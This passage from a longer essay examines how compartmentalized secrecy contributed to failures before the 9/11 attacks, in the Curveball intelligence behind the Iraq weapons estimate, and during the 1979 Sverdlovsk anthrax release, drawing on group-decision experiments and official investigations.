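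Later work has confirmed the basic result. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. It also reports that larger groups talk longer but do not necessarily share more of what only one member knows. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose a worse option even though the experimenters paid members to find the best one and gave them all the same reasons to prefer it, so indifference among student participants does not fully explain the failure.

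Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch pooled 72 studies of about 4,800 groups and found that teams that shared more information tended to perform better under every condition they compared. This is a correlation, and good teams may just talk more, but it fits the difference between the informed and divided groups in the experiments.

Even a complete exchange of facts may come too late. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested people individually. Each participant read partial information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Participants hardly ever identified the best candidate. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 67 percent of the fully informed students preferred the best candidate, A, before any discussion. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that people use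 facts better when they have them before forming a view. An engineer who is given access to new facts after approving a design may look at them mainly for signs that he was right.

These experiments are short and their participants have little at stake, and a hazard may get more attention than a candidate's opinion on visiting hours. The experimenters also arranged the facts to mislead, though the same arrangement can arise in a weapons program without anyone intending it. Everyone on Novak's missile has the specification, with its reassuring temperature range, while she and the guidance engineer each hold one of the two facts that together contradict it. If the compartments disappeared and everyone met, they would be most likely to discuss the specification.

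Therefore, even when people are allowed to talk, someone has to look for the facts that only one person knows, as a deadlock detector does. That search can still fail, as it did when Segrè missed the boxes behind the wall at Oak Ridge.

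## Intelligence that moved up but not across: 9/11 and the Iraq weapons estimate

The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment could tell each other anything, but intelligence officers work under need-to-know rules and report mainly to superiors in their own agency. When information travels up within one organization or channel without passing across to others who could use it, this is called stovepiping, after the image of several stoves in one building, each with its own chimney. In *How to Do It?* (2004), a chapter of its final report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 9/11 Commission warned that these separate channels would be hard to break down because each department had a legal and political claim to its own.

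Stovepiping, in which intelligence moves up separate channels but not across them, can lead to two opposite errors. Agencies can miss a real threat because nobody puts the pieces of the warning together, as US agencies did before September 2001. They can also leave a false report uncorrected because the doubts about it went up a different channel, as US agencies did before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

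### Two travelers

In late 1999 the NSA intercepted communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. Its analysts learned that men called Nawaf, Khalid and Salem were planning to meet in Malaysia. The three men were Nawaf al Hazmi, Khalid al Mihdhar and Hazmi's younger brother, al Qaeda members who later helped hijack the airliner that struck the Pentagon.

The NSA's database held enough information to work out Nawaf's surname. With the surname, the State Department could have found that he had a US visa, issued in the same city as Mihdhar's and on almost the same day. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the NSA saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, so it waited for a request that never came. In Halpern and Moses's terms, the government had distributed knowledge that two suspected terrorists travelling together could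 both enter the United States, but no official knew it.

The CIA did better with Mihdhar. American officials tracked him from Yemen to Kuala Lumpur, where he arrived on 5 January 2000, and obtained a photocopy of his passport that showed his US visa. CIA officers briefed the director of the FBI on the operation and promised to tell the bureau if an FBI angle emerged. The visa was presumably such an angle, because the FBI was responsible for investigating terrorists inside the United States. But the CIA did not tell the FBI about the visa or put Mihdhar on the State Department's terrorist watchlist.

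That same day, somebody at CIA headquarters wrote in a cable to officials around the world that the FBI had received Mihdhar's travel documents. The 9/11 Commission's *Three 9/11 Hijackers* concluded that the evidence did not support this. The mistake probably mattered, since anyone who read the cable would have thought the FBI already had the information. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit had drafted a message to tell the bureau about the visa. A CIA officer told him to hold it, and nobody involved could remember why.

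On 8 January Mihdhar and two companions flew to Bangkok. The CIA's officers there got word too late to follow them, and the men disappeared. In early March, the Bangkok officers reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. Nobody had noticed that Mihdhar was on the same flight. The 9/11 Commission found that no one outside the CIA's Counterterrorist Center learned of any of this. Several people in the Bin Laden unit opened the cable about Los Angeles and did nothing, and the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work. By then the two men were living in San Diego under their real names.

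The CIA got another chance in January 2001, while it and the FBI were investigating the bombing of the USS Cole in Yemen, which had killed 17 American sailors. An informant looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and identified Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing. This connected Mihdhar to Khallad. The informant worked for both agencies, but he spoke almost no English, and the FBI agent who met him did not understand his languages. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, the agent's CIA colleague was a friend but usually had no time to translate. The agent later received the reports that the CIA distributed to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in the CIA's internal operational reports, which he could not see.

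The CIA officer did not remember the identification and may not have understood its importance, so the closed channel was only one cause. But it took away the agent's chance to notice what his colleague had missed.

### The meeting of 11 June 2001

That spring, as reports of a coming attack multiplied, a CIA official on loan to the FBI started wondering about the Malaysian meeting. The 9/11 Commission calls him "John." In May he reread the old cables, including those about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. But he was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia, and he did not suggest to his FBI counterpart that either man might be in the United States.

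He did give three of the surveillance photographs to an FBI analyst, "Jane," who took them to New York on 11 June and showed them to the FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing. A CIA analyst, "Dave," also went. Together, the people in the room knew enough to start looking for Mihdhar.

| Who | What they knew | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Dave | Mihdhar had a US visa and had planned to visit New York; Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles; an informant had linked Mihdhar to Khallad | He believed he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information, and nobody asked what he knew |
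| Jane | NSA reports linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility | The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission |
| The Cole agents | They knew of the facility from an earlier bombing case | They asked why the CIA had taken the photographs, but got no answer that would have made the connection |

This resembles Stasser and Titus's groups, whose members held different pieces of information, but here people were also restricted in what they could say. Jane assumed that Dave would have volunteered the answers if he had them, but he did not feel free to talk. Novak might misread the guidance engineer's silence in the same way.

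Mihdhar had left the United States a year earlier and needed a new visa to return. He got one two days after the meeting and landed in New York on 4 July.

### "The wall"

The warning on Jane's NSA reports came from restrictions that officials called "the wall," which had little to do with keeping secrets from spies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 let the FBI get a special warrant to watch agents of foreign powers without meeting the usual standard for a criminal case. To keep prosecutors from using these searches to avoid the ordinary rules, the courts approved them only if their main purpose was intelligence. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for passing the results to prosecutors.

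The procedures required sharing and regulated how it should happen, but the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004) traces how officials made them much stricter in practice. The Justice Department office that submitted warrant requests to the court made itself the gatekeeper and threatened to stop submitting the FBI's requests if it could not control the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could end a career. Agents began to believe that nothing obtained under the 1978 law could go to colleagues working on criminal cases, and later that no intelligence at all could. The NSA added its own warnings to reports about Bin Laden. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that the sharing Reno had required was not happening.

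The misunderstanding was most clearly harmful in August 2001. John had asked "Mary," an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to go through the Malaysian material in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and saw at once what it meant. The next day immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. The two analysts got both men onto the watchlist, and Jane asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar. She marked the request "Routine," which gave the office 30 days to respond.

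One of the Cole agents read the request and wanted to join the search. Jane told him that the wall barred criminal investigators from taking part and that he had to destroy his copy. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die." The 9/11 Commission concluded that Jane had misread the rules, because the agent could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him. The search went instead to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and on 11 September he was asking the Los Angeles office for help.

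The rule that kept the agent out therefore differed from the written one. Such differences are likely when officials can lose their careers for sharing too much but suffer nothing for sharing too little. To judge a secrecy system, investigators need to learn what cautious employees believe the regulations forbid, as well as read the regulations themselves.

### Phoenix, Minneapolis and a nickname

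Other warnings stalled inside a single agency. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters that Bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and proposed that the bureau list the schools and contact them. The managers he addressed did not see his memo until after the attacks. The agent was thinking of bombs on airliners rather than suicide pilots, and the 9/11 Commission did not believe that following his advice would have exposed the plot, though doing so might have made headquarters take the next case more seriously.

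That case involved Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying who wanted to learn to "take off and land" a Boeing 747. FBI agents in Minneapolis suspected he was planning a hijacking, and immigration officers arrested him in August for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but officials at FBI headquarters thought the agents lacked the evidence for a criminal or an intelligence warrant.

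This time the information passed between the agencies but not up to the head of the FBI. On 23 August CIA officers briefed their director, George Tenet, on the case under the title "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." The acting director of the FBI did not hear of it until 11 September, although his own agents had opened the investigation. Tenet regarded it as the FBI's business and did not raise it with the bureau or the White House.

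Headquarters could also have obtained evidence that might have changed its mind. Two days after the attacks, the British government obtained intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp. The FBI also learned that Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist already cooperating with investigators, recognized him from the camps.

Another failure happened within the CIA. In April 2001 its analysts began studying reports about a man known as Mukhtar who was apparently helping to plan terrorist attacks. In June the agency learned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who turned out to be the chief planner of the 11 September attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On 28 August the Bin Laden unit received a cable reporting that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody connected it with the earlier reports. The CIA had given Mohammed's file to a branch that caught fugitives,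 and no unit had the job of analysing new information about him. Wider access to files would have made little difference, because the agency already had all of these reports.

### Knowing in advance who will need a fact

The 9/11 Commission described three ways information failed to move: it was available but nobody asked for it, an agency distributed it only in a compartmented channel, or people asked for it but the holder could not share it. The commissioners attributed all three to a system that required people to demonstrate a need to know. Such a system assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and that the risk of disclosure outweighs the benefit of wider sharing. The commissioners thought the second assumption had made more sense in the Cold War.

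This is the third premise of the case against compartments, and the New York meeting supports it well. The officials who restricted the NSA's reports could not have known that agents in New York would recognize the facility. The NSA's failure to look up Nawaf's surname supports the premise less, because no rule would have stopped the agency from answering the CIA. The commission's argument still partly applies, because staff working under need-to-know rules may get used to waiting for requests even when no rule requires it.

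The commissioners proposed separating the content of each report from its source when an officer first writes it. The report would begin with the information in its most widely shareable form that was still meaningful. Any user of a network linking the agencies could search for it, and would no longer have to prove a need for the information before learning that it existed. The user could then ask for more, and the system would grant or refuse the request and record who had looked.

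Such a network might well have helped in January 2001. The FBI agent could have learned that Khallad had been with Mihdhar in Kuala Lumpur, without getting access to the rest of the CIA's operational files. The network would not have helped with the cable from Bangkok, which several people opened and ignored. It would also let a single leaker take far more, as the government found after it began sharing more widely.

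### The dispute over "connecting the dots"

The 9/11 Commission wrote that labels such as "information sharing" were too narrow and described "the symptoms, not the disease," although it also used the popular phrase "connect the dots" in the same chapter. In each of its examples, nobody was in charge of the case with the power to collect intelligence from every agency, assign tasks and check that people did them. The commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician responsible for the patient. The head of CIA operations told the commission that everyone involved had been responsible for the two travelers. The chief of the unit that tracked al Qaeda did not think it was his job to direct what others did.

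These two diagnoses lead to different remedies. Opening the files would help a lot if need-to-know was the main problem, but if nobody was managing the case, more people could have seen the same cable and still overlooked it. Both failures occurred in the case of Mihdhar and Hazmi, but the lack of a manager affected more of it. A manager with authority over the case would also have had reason to challenge the restrictions, as Oppenheimer and Feynman did at Oak Ridge.

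The political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) puts more weight on organization, arguing in *Spying Blind* that the intelligence agencies failed to adapt to the end of the Cold War because of their cultures, promotion incentives and fragmented structure. The CIA had not been in the habit of putting al Qaeda members on a watchlist, so its officers did not think to do it. The FBI could not search its own case files for the words "flight training school," so a Minneapolis agent could not easily have found the Phoenix memo even if no rule had prevented it. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for improving intelligence. The agencies fully carried out 35 and took no action on 268.

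That count shows that officials knew about the problems and did not fix them, but not that the missing reforms would have stopped the attacks. Zegart's explanation also partly overlaps with one based on secrecy. One of the incentives she criticizes rewarded officials for staying within their own agencies, and need-to-know rules gave them a respectable reason to do so.

Others doubt that any reform could have made the warning reliable. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote soon after the attacks that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures." Zegart quotes him and agrees, but argues that the American system was far from the best. The judge Richard Posner, reviewing the commission's report in 2004, argued that surprise attacks often succeed however well a government is organized, and that the commission's evidence did not support its plan to centralize intelligence.

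Hindsight makes the warnings look easier to connect than they were. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that warnings about terrorism numbered in the tens of thousands and probably the hundreds of thousands. Searching that many for suspicious combinations would also have turned up many false plots. Hindsight can similarly make an accident blamed on compartmentalization look easier to prevent than it was.

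The 9/11 Commission's staff answered the objection for the first reports on Nawaf and Khalid. Analysts told the commission that the sources behind those reports were among the very best on al Qaeda, and the reports arrived around the turn of the millennium, when senior officials were meeting almost daily about a possible attack. An official did not need to know the future to see that those names deserved a search. This answer is persuasive for January 2000 but would be much weaker for the Phoenix memo, which was one agent's theory.

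It is also unclear how much the search would have achieved. The State Department's watchlist could have kept Mihdhar and Hazmi out of the country, but it did not stop anyone from boarding a domestic flight. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had worked around the loss of other recruits. But the 9/11 Commission thought that just detaining the two men in August 2001 could have derailed the plan, and that questioning them might have led to others involved in it.

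### What the top knew and the field did not

Most arguments about the failure to piece together the 9/11 plot concern facts that different agencies held. Senior officials also knew how alarming the threat reports were, but secrecy kept this from the people who might have found the plotters.

On 5 July 2001, officials from the CIA and the White House briefed several domestic agencies on the threat. Attendees recalled being told not to pass on what they heard, which they took to mean that they could tell their superiors but not warn their field offices. A White House official instead remembered the agencies being advised to do what they could within the classification rules. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could send to the field but never got one. At the Pentagon, intelligence and plans about al Qaeda arrived in a red zip-lock package, and many generals and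 admirals lacked the clearances to see its contents.

On 6 August the president received an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." The version that a wider group of officials read the next day had the same title but left out the references to hijacking and to people watching buildings in New York. Versions for wider circulation usually contained less to protect sources and methods.

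The closest comparison is December 1999. Jordan had arrested al Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and an American customs inspector had caught Ressam crossing from Canada with explosives. The arrests were on the evening news, the FBI shared far more than usual, and warnings reached local police and airport managers who had never seen such information before. The 9/11 Commission credited the resulting alertness to shared information at least as much as to existing anxiety about computer failures at the new year. But officials in 1999 were sharing news of arrests of specific people, while in 2001 they had only vague reports, mostly about threats overseas. Sending those reports to every field office might have produced the same alertness, or it might have added to the warnings that people had learned to ignore.

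### Curveball

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, wrongly stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. A presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 that almost everything the agencies believed about the mobile plants had come from one man, who had made it up.

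Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and gave their accounts to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, which distributed about a hundred reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. CIA weapons analysts found the reports detailed and technically plausible, and relied on them heavily.

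Several people had doubts about Curveball. A Defense Department doctor working with the CIA met him in May 2000 and thought he was hung over. The doctor also noticed that Curveball spoke good English, although the Germans had told the Americans that he spoke none. In 2002 another allied service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behavior was typical of a fabricator, though the service still tended to believe much of his story. That autumn a German official warned the head of the CIA's European operations over lunch that Curveball might be inventing things.

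The Germans refused to let American officers question Curveball directly, saying that he disliked Americans. The way the American agencies divided the work made his story even harder to check. The Defense Intelligence Agency's officers saw their job as passing reports along and left the checking to others. CIA operations officers were trained to judge informants, but they were not running this one. Analysts received his claims in formal reports that anyone with access could look up, while doubts about him mostly travelled in operational messages, emails and conversations. An analyst could read dozens of reports of Curveball's claims without learning that people who had dealt with him distrusted him.

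But CIA operations officers and weapons analysts did eventually argue about Curveball face to face, in December 2002, and the analysts who believed him prevailed. They already expected to find a weapons program. When satellite pictures showed a wall where Curveball had described trucks driving in and out, analysts attributed the contradiction to Iraqi deception. More information may not correct people who reason this way, because they can treat contrary evidence as a sign of how well the enemy is hiding.

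In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's story to argue for war in a speech to the United Nations. The doctor had seen a draft and objected. According to a Senate committee's 2004 report, a CIA official replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said." The head of European operations later said he had also warned the CIA's leaders, but Tenet and his deputy did not remember the warning.

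A simpler breakdown involved another informant on the mobile plants. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concluded by May 2002 that he was a fabricator and sent out a notice saying so, but nobody withdrew his original report, which helped support both the estimate and Powell's speech. The agency had shared the correction, but a reader who found the report would not necessarily find the notice.

The CIA also treated some later objectors badly. After the invasion, analysts went to Iraq and found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, about when he claimed to have begun work on the mobile plants. One analyst who pressed the CIA to reconsider told the Robb-Silberman commission that his office director had accused him of "making waves." This happened too late to explain the estimate, but it suggests what an analyst could expect for raising doubts. The commission found no evidence that politicians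 had pressed analysts to change their judgments before the war, but it did find that analysts worked in a climate that discouraged skepticism.

The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes shows that experts can share a disagreement openly and still get the answer wrong. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes. The CIA said they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and it was right. Its dissent appeared in the estimate, but most agencies sided with the CIA. The Army's rocket specialists also wrongly judged the tubes unsuited to rockets, an error the Robb-Silberman commission blamed on poor research.

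### How much was secrecy?

The failures can be sorted by asking whether the people who could have acted lacked the information because somebody had restricted it.

| Failure | Main cause | Would wider access alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI did not learn that Khallad had met Mihdhar | Withheld information | Probably, if the agent had read the report |
| The Cole agents learned nothing useful on 11 June 2001 | Withheld information | Probably |
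| Jane kept a Cole agent out of the search for Mihdhar | A mistaken belief about the rules | He already had permission |
| CIA officers ignored the cable about Los Angeles | Nobody was responsible | No |
| The CIA did not connect Mukhtar with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed | Nobody was responsible | No |
| American officers could not question Curveball | Withheld information | Possibly |
| Analysts explained away the evidence against Curveball | Assumptions | No |
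| The agencies misjudged the aluminum tubes | Assumptions and poor research | No |

The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. Limits on access, real or imagined, played a direct part in only three: the identification of Khallad, the June meeting in New York and the August search. In most of the others, officials had the relevant fact but did not see its importance or did not think it was their job to pass it on. The count is rough because it gives every opportunity equal weight and leaves out the instructions that kept field offices from hearing about the threat. The June meeting may have mattered as much as several of the others combined, since it brought people who had the facts together with investigators who were eager to use them.

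The most damaging restriction in the Iraq case was probably Germany's refusal to let Americans question Curveball. CIA officers interviewed him in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later. By then analysts had found in Iraq plenty of evidence against him, so the interviews do not prove that earlier access would have exposed him. In 2002 the CIA's weapons analysts might have explained away a bad interview, as they had explained away the wall.

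## The 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The danger came from a secret program itself, whereas before September 2001 American agencies failed to piece together somebody else's plot. Secrecy could have done harm before the accident, while people were dying, and afterward, when the program should have been learning from what went wrong. The evidence is much better for some of these stages than for others.

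### A program in compartments

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in the 1920s and greatly expanded the program in the early 1970s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a military branch and an ostensibly civilian one. The Ministry of Defense ran the military institutes, including the one in Sverdlovsk, which grew bacteria in bulk inside a walled base called Compound 19. The institute's stated purpose was research on military hygiene. The civilian branch, Biopreparat, was presented as a pharmaceutical agency. Planners used the code name Ferment for weapons against people and Ekology for weapons against animals and crops.

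Ken Alibek, an army doctor who became Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he writes that staff could not be told what colleagues elsewhere in the organization were doing, or even where they were. Officers posed as civilian scientists, and Alibek carried two sets of identity papers, only one of which gave his rank. In 1988 he helped three colonels work out how long it would take to fill missiles with anthrax. The colonels knew little about microbes, and they did not tell him which cities they would target. But people gossiped, and he says the staff always knew far more than their leaders imagined.

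The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The Communist Party's top bodies and the military's General Staff made the main decisions about the program, so some of their members must have known it broke the treaty. Alibek says many of the nation's leaders did not know the plants were producing weapons.

Scientists in the secret laboratories knew what they were making, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave them a false reason for making it. In compulsory briefings, KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Some of the scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague later interviewed had found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks that senior KGB officials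 had access to the truth but did not necessarily pass it down.

### The missing filter

Workers at Compound 19 dried the anthrax bacteria and ground the spores into a powder fine enough to reach deep into the lungs. Filters cleaned the dryers' exhaust before it left the building. In most accounts, somebody removed a filter and the next shift did not know, but almost all the other details vary.

Alibek was in Siberia at the time and later pieced his version together from people who had been at the plant and officers who had run the cleanup. On Friday 30 March, he says, a technician took out a clogged filter and left a note for his supervisor, Nikolai Chernyshov. Chernyshov did not copy the note into the logbook. The night manager read the logbook, saw nothing unusual and started the machines. A worker noticed several hours later that the filter was missing.

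Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, written by researchers who had interviewed scientists, doctors and technicians from the city, gives a different version. On 2 April the day crew removed two filters to check how well they worked. The crew later claimed to have told the operations center not to use that dryer, but the night crew did not get the message. With those filters gone, another one clogged and burst. The night crew noticed the pressure change immediately but took three hours to shut everything down. In this version the base's commander reported the accident to the Ministry of Defense in Moscow, which told him to keep quiet. Alibek says nobody alerted the ministry at first.

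*The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (Guillemin, 2002) mentions another possibility, that the filtration system was simply outdated and inadequate. No foreigner has ever been allowed into Compound 19 to check.

If either account of the shifts is right, compartmentalization had little to do with the mistake, which could also have happened in an ordinary factory. The people who removed the filter and the people who started the dryers worked on the same machines, and no secrecy rule stopped one shift from telling the next that the filter was missing.

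Secrecy is easier to blame for the plant's location. When the army opened the laboratory in 1949, it stood well outside the city. By the mid-1960s Sverdlovsk had grown around it, but the Ministry of Defense still enlarged the laboratory. Residents who did not know what the plant made could not object to living beside it. Alibek adds that party officials understood how deadly the weapons were but not the particular hazards of making them.

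Yet Soviet officials had once understood this risk well. In 1937 a scientist working on a plague vaccine unknowingly infected himself and traveled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved his institute to an island about 350 kilometers away. The program was already secret then, so the later decision to produce anthrax inside a city may owe as much to convenience or forgetfulness as to secrecy, and the evidence that secrecy caused the accident is weak.

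### Six weeks of deaths

The first victims fell ill on about 4 April. On 7 and 8 April, doctors at city hospitals became alarmed as seemingly healthy people died suddenly. The doctors apparently had not heard that veterinary laboratories had been confirming anthrax in animals south of the city since 5 April. Many feared a contagious disease, and some doctors and nurses refused to come to work. Others stayed at their hospitals to avoid infecting their families.

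Inhaled anthrax is hard to recognize because it begins like flu. The Southeast Missourian's *A secret tragedy* describes a fit 64-year-old whom doctors sent home with what they called a bad cold. Medics in protective suits came for him the next day. His family later watched his burial under police guard. Doctors told them he had died of anthrax, but nobody explained how he caught it.

On 10 April the pathologist Faina Abramova performed an autopsy and recognized the bleeding around the brain that is typical of anthrax. A laboratory confirmed the diagnosis the next day. By then at least 21 people had died. A team from Moscow arrived on 12 April, reassured the hospital staff that anthrax does not spread from person to person, and began treating patients aggressively.

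The doctors now knew the disease but not its source. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Posters and newspapers warned people not to eat uninspected meat, and guards at checkpoints confiscated and burned it. Police shot stray dogs. Alibek heard that KGB officers dressed as doctors visited bereaved families with false death certificates and that several meat vendors went to prison. The KGB also confiscated the hospitals' records, although Abramova managed to hide her notes and tissue samples.

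### The map and the wind

In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson brought a team to the city. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the epidemic without the confiscated records. They started with a list of 68 dead that the government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies and surviving hospital lists, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

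Most of the dead lived in one district, but about a third lived elsewhere, so a map of the victims' homes would have been misleading. The team instead worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They had both home and work addresses for 66 patients, who were not the same group as the 66 dead. Fifty-seven of these patients had probably spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

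The cases of five men who neither lived nor regularly worked in the area helped to date the release. The men had attended daytime classes for army reservists at a base next to Compound 19. Relatives, one of whom had diary notes, said the classes began on Monday 2 April. City airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. that day. It did not blow in that direction again before the first people fell ill, and seldom did for the rest of the month. The line of the strip, extended into the countryside, passed through six villages where animals had died of anthrax, the farthest 50 kilometers away.

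Together these facts are very hard to explain by contaminated meat, and they also conflict with the stories about the filter. Alibek's date is three days too early. He defends it by suggesting that the KGB altered medical records, but that would not explain the airport's weather records or a family's diary. He also says nearly all the night workers at a nearby ceramics factory died, whereas Meselson and colleagues counted 18 patients among its roughly 1,500 daytime employees. Scientific American's version has the right date, but a night crew starting work on the evening of 2 April would probably have released the spores after the wind had changed and the reservists had gone home. The witnesses may have remembered the mistake correctly but misremembered which shift made it.

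The team also estimated how many spores had escaped. About 2 percent of the workers in the factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometers from Compound 19, were infected. The team started from an American military estimate that inhaling about 8,000 spores would kill half the people exposed. Assuming that people vary in susceptibility as much as monkeys do, it calculated that nine spores would kill 2 percent. It then used a model of how the cloud spread to estimate that about four billion spores had escaped, weighing a few milligrams. Under different assumptions about susceptibility, the estimate was 150 times as large, or nearly a gram.

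American intelligence analysts thought the lower estimate of the amount released was far too small. The Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested as much as ten kilograms. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, and other experts "hooted" at the lower estimate. The source of the spores can be identified without settling the quantity, but the quantity mattered because the Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research, which might explain a tiny release but not a large one.

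Later genetic work supported some of Alibek's other claims. He wrote that the plant's strain, Anthrax 836, came from a rodent caught in the sewers of Kirov after a leak in 1953. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* found that the bacteria in a victim's tissue were consistent with that origin. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced bacterial DNA from two victims. They found no sign of genetic engineering or of resistance to antibiotics such as penicillin.

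### Whom a warning could have saved

Penicillin or a similar antibiotic can stop inhaled anthrax if a patient takes it early, ideally before symptoms appear. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had antibiotics but did not know who needed them. Medical teams gave tetracycline to the households of people already ill. This made sense if families had shared bad meat, but it missed the people who had been working beside a victim when the cloud passed.

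Many of the people exposed could still have been treated before they fell ill. Anthrax spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, and the most common delay between exposure and illness was nine or ten days. The last patient fell ill 43 days after the release. At least 27 of the 66 people who died first had symptoms on 12 April or later, after the laboratory had confirmed anthrax, according to the dates that Meselson and colleagues list. With a warning that named Compound 19 and the direction of the wind, doctors would have known roughly whom to treat. About 7,000 people lived in the most exposed neighborhood south of the two bases, a manageable number for a city that vaccinated tens of thousands.

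Guillemin counts 17 people who died without going to hospital after the public health campaign had begun. She suspects they dismissed their early symptoms. The official advice warned about suspicious meat, so someone who had not eaten any had good reason to think they had an ordinary cough.

A warning would not have saved all of these people. Nobody in the city knew how long spores could survive in the lungs, so doctors might have stopped the antibiotics too soon. Doctors also do not always act on warnings. When somebody mailed anthrax to American offices in 2001, doctors at first misdiagnosed 10 of the 11 patients who had inhaled it. Six of these patients worked in postal facilities that the news media had already linked to the letters.

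It is also unclear when the army knew. Guillemin allows that officers may not have realized at first that the release was a catastrophe. But a Compound 19 employee fell ill on 7 April and died two days later. From then on, at the latest, the army had strong reason to suspect the cause, yet it let the city's doctors keep looking for bad meat for more than a month. This is the best-documented harm from secrecy at Sverdlovsk, but it came from concealing a known danger rather than from dividing knowledge so finely that nobody could recognize the danger.

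The evidence is against Alibek's claim that the cover-up also caused a second wave of illness when city workers hosed down roofs and trees and stirred the spores up again. Settled spores do not easily become airborne again, and the number of new fatal cases fell steadily from week to week.

### How the outside experts went wrong

News of the epidemic reached the West in late 1979. American intelligence agencies soon concluded that a weapons plant had released anthrax, while Soviet officials insisted that contaminated meat was the cause. The microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas, who later wrote the history of the Soviet program, argued in 1980 that no nation "would be so stupid as to locate" such a plant near a large population. Alibek and Handelman quote his remark at the start of their chapter on the accident.

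Meselson also doubted the American explanation. In 1980 the CIA asked him to examine its evidence, much of it secondhand reports from Soviet doctors. An American physicist who lived in Sverdlovsk during the epidemic had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped to discredit another American accusation backed by the same agencies, that Soviet allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain."

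Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, which was closed to foreigners. In his September 1986 memo, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, he describes renewing his request through Martin Kaplan of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs. The Soviet government let him talk to doctors in Moscow instead. He told American officials that the doctors' story "seemed to hang together," though he wanted to check it. After Soviet physicians presented their case in the United States in 1988, he called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

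He was wrong, but the story was plausible. Anthrax was native to the region, and veterinarians had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The length of the epidemic also seemed to point to meat. Experts believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days, so a single cloud should not have caused new cases for six weeks, whereas families could have been eating meat from their refrigerators all that time. American analysts shared this belief about inhaled anthrax and concluded that the cloud had caused the early deaths and meat from infected cattle had caused the later ones.

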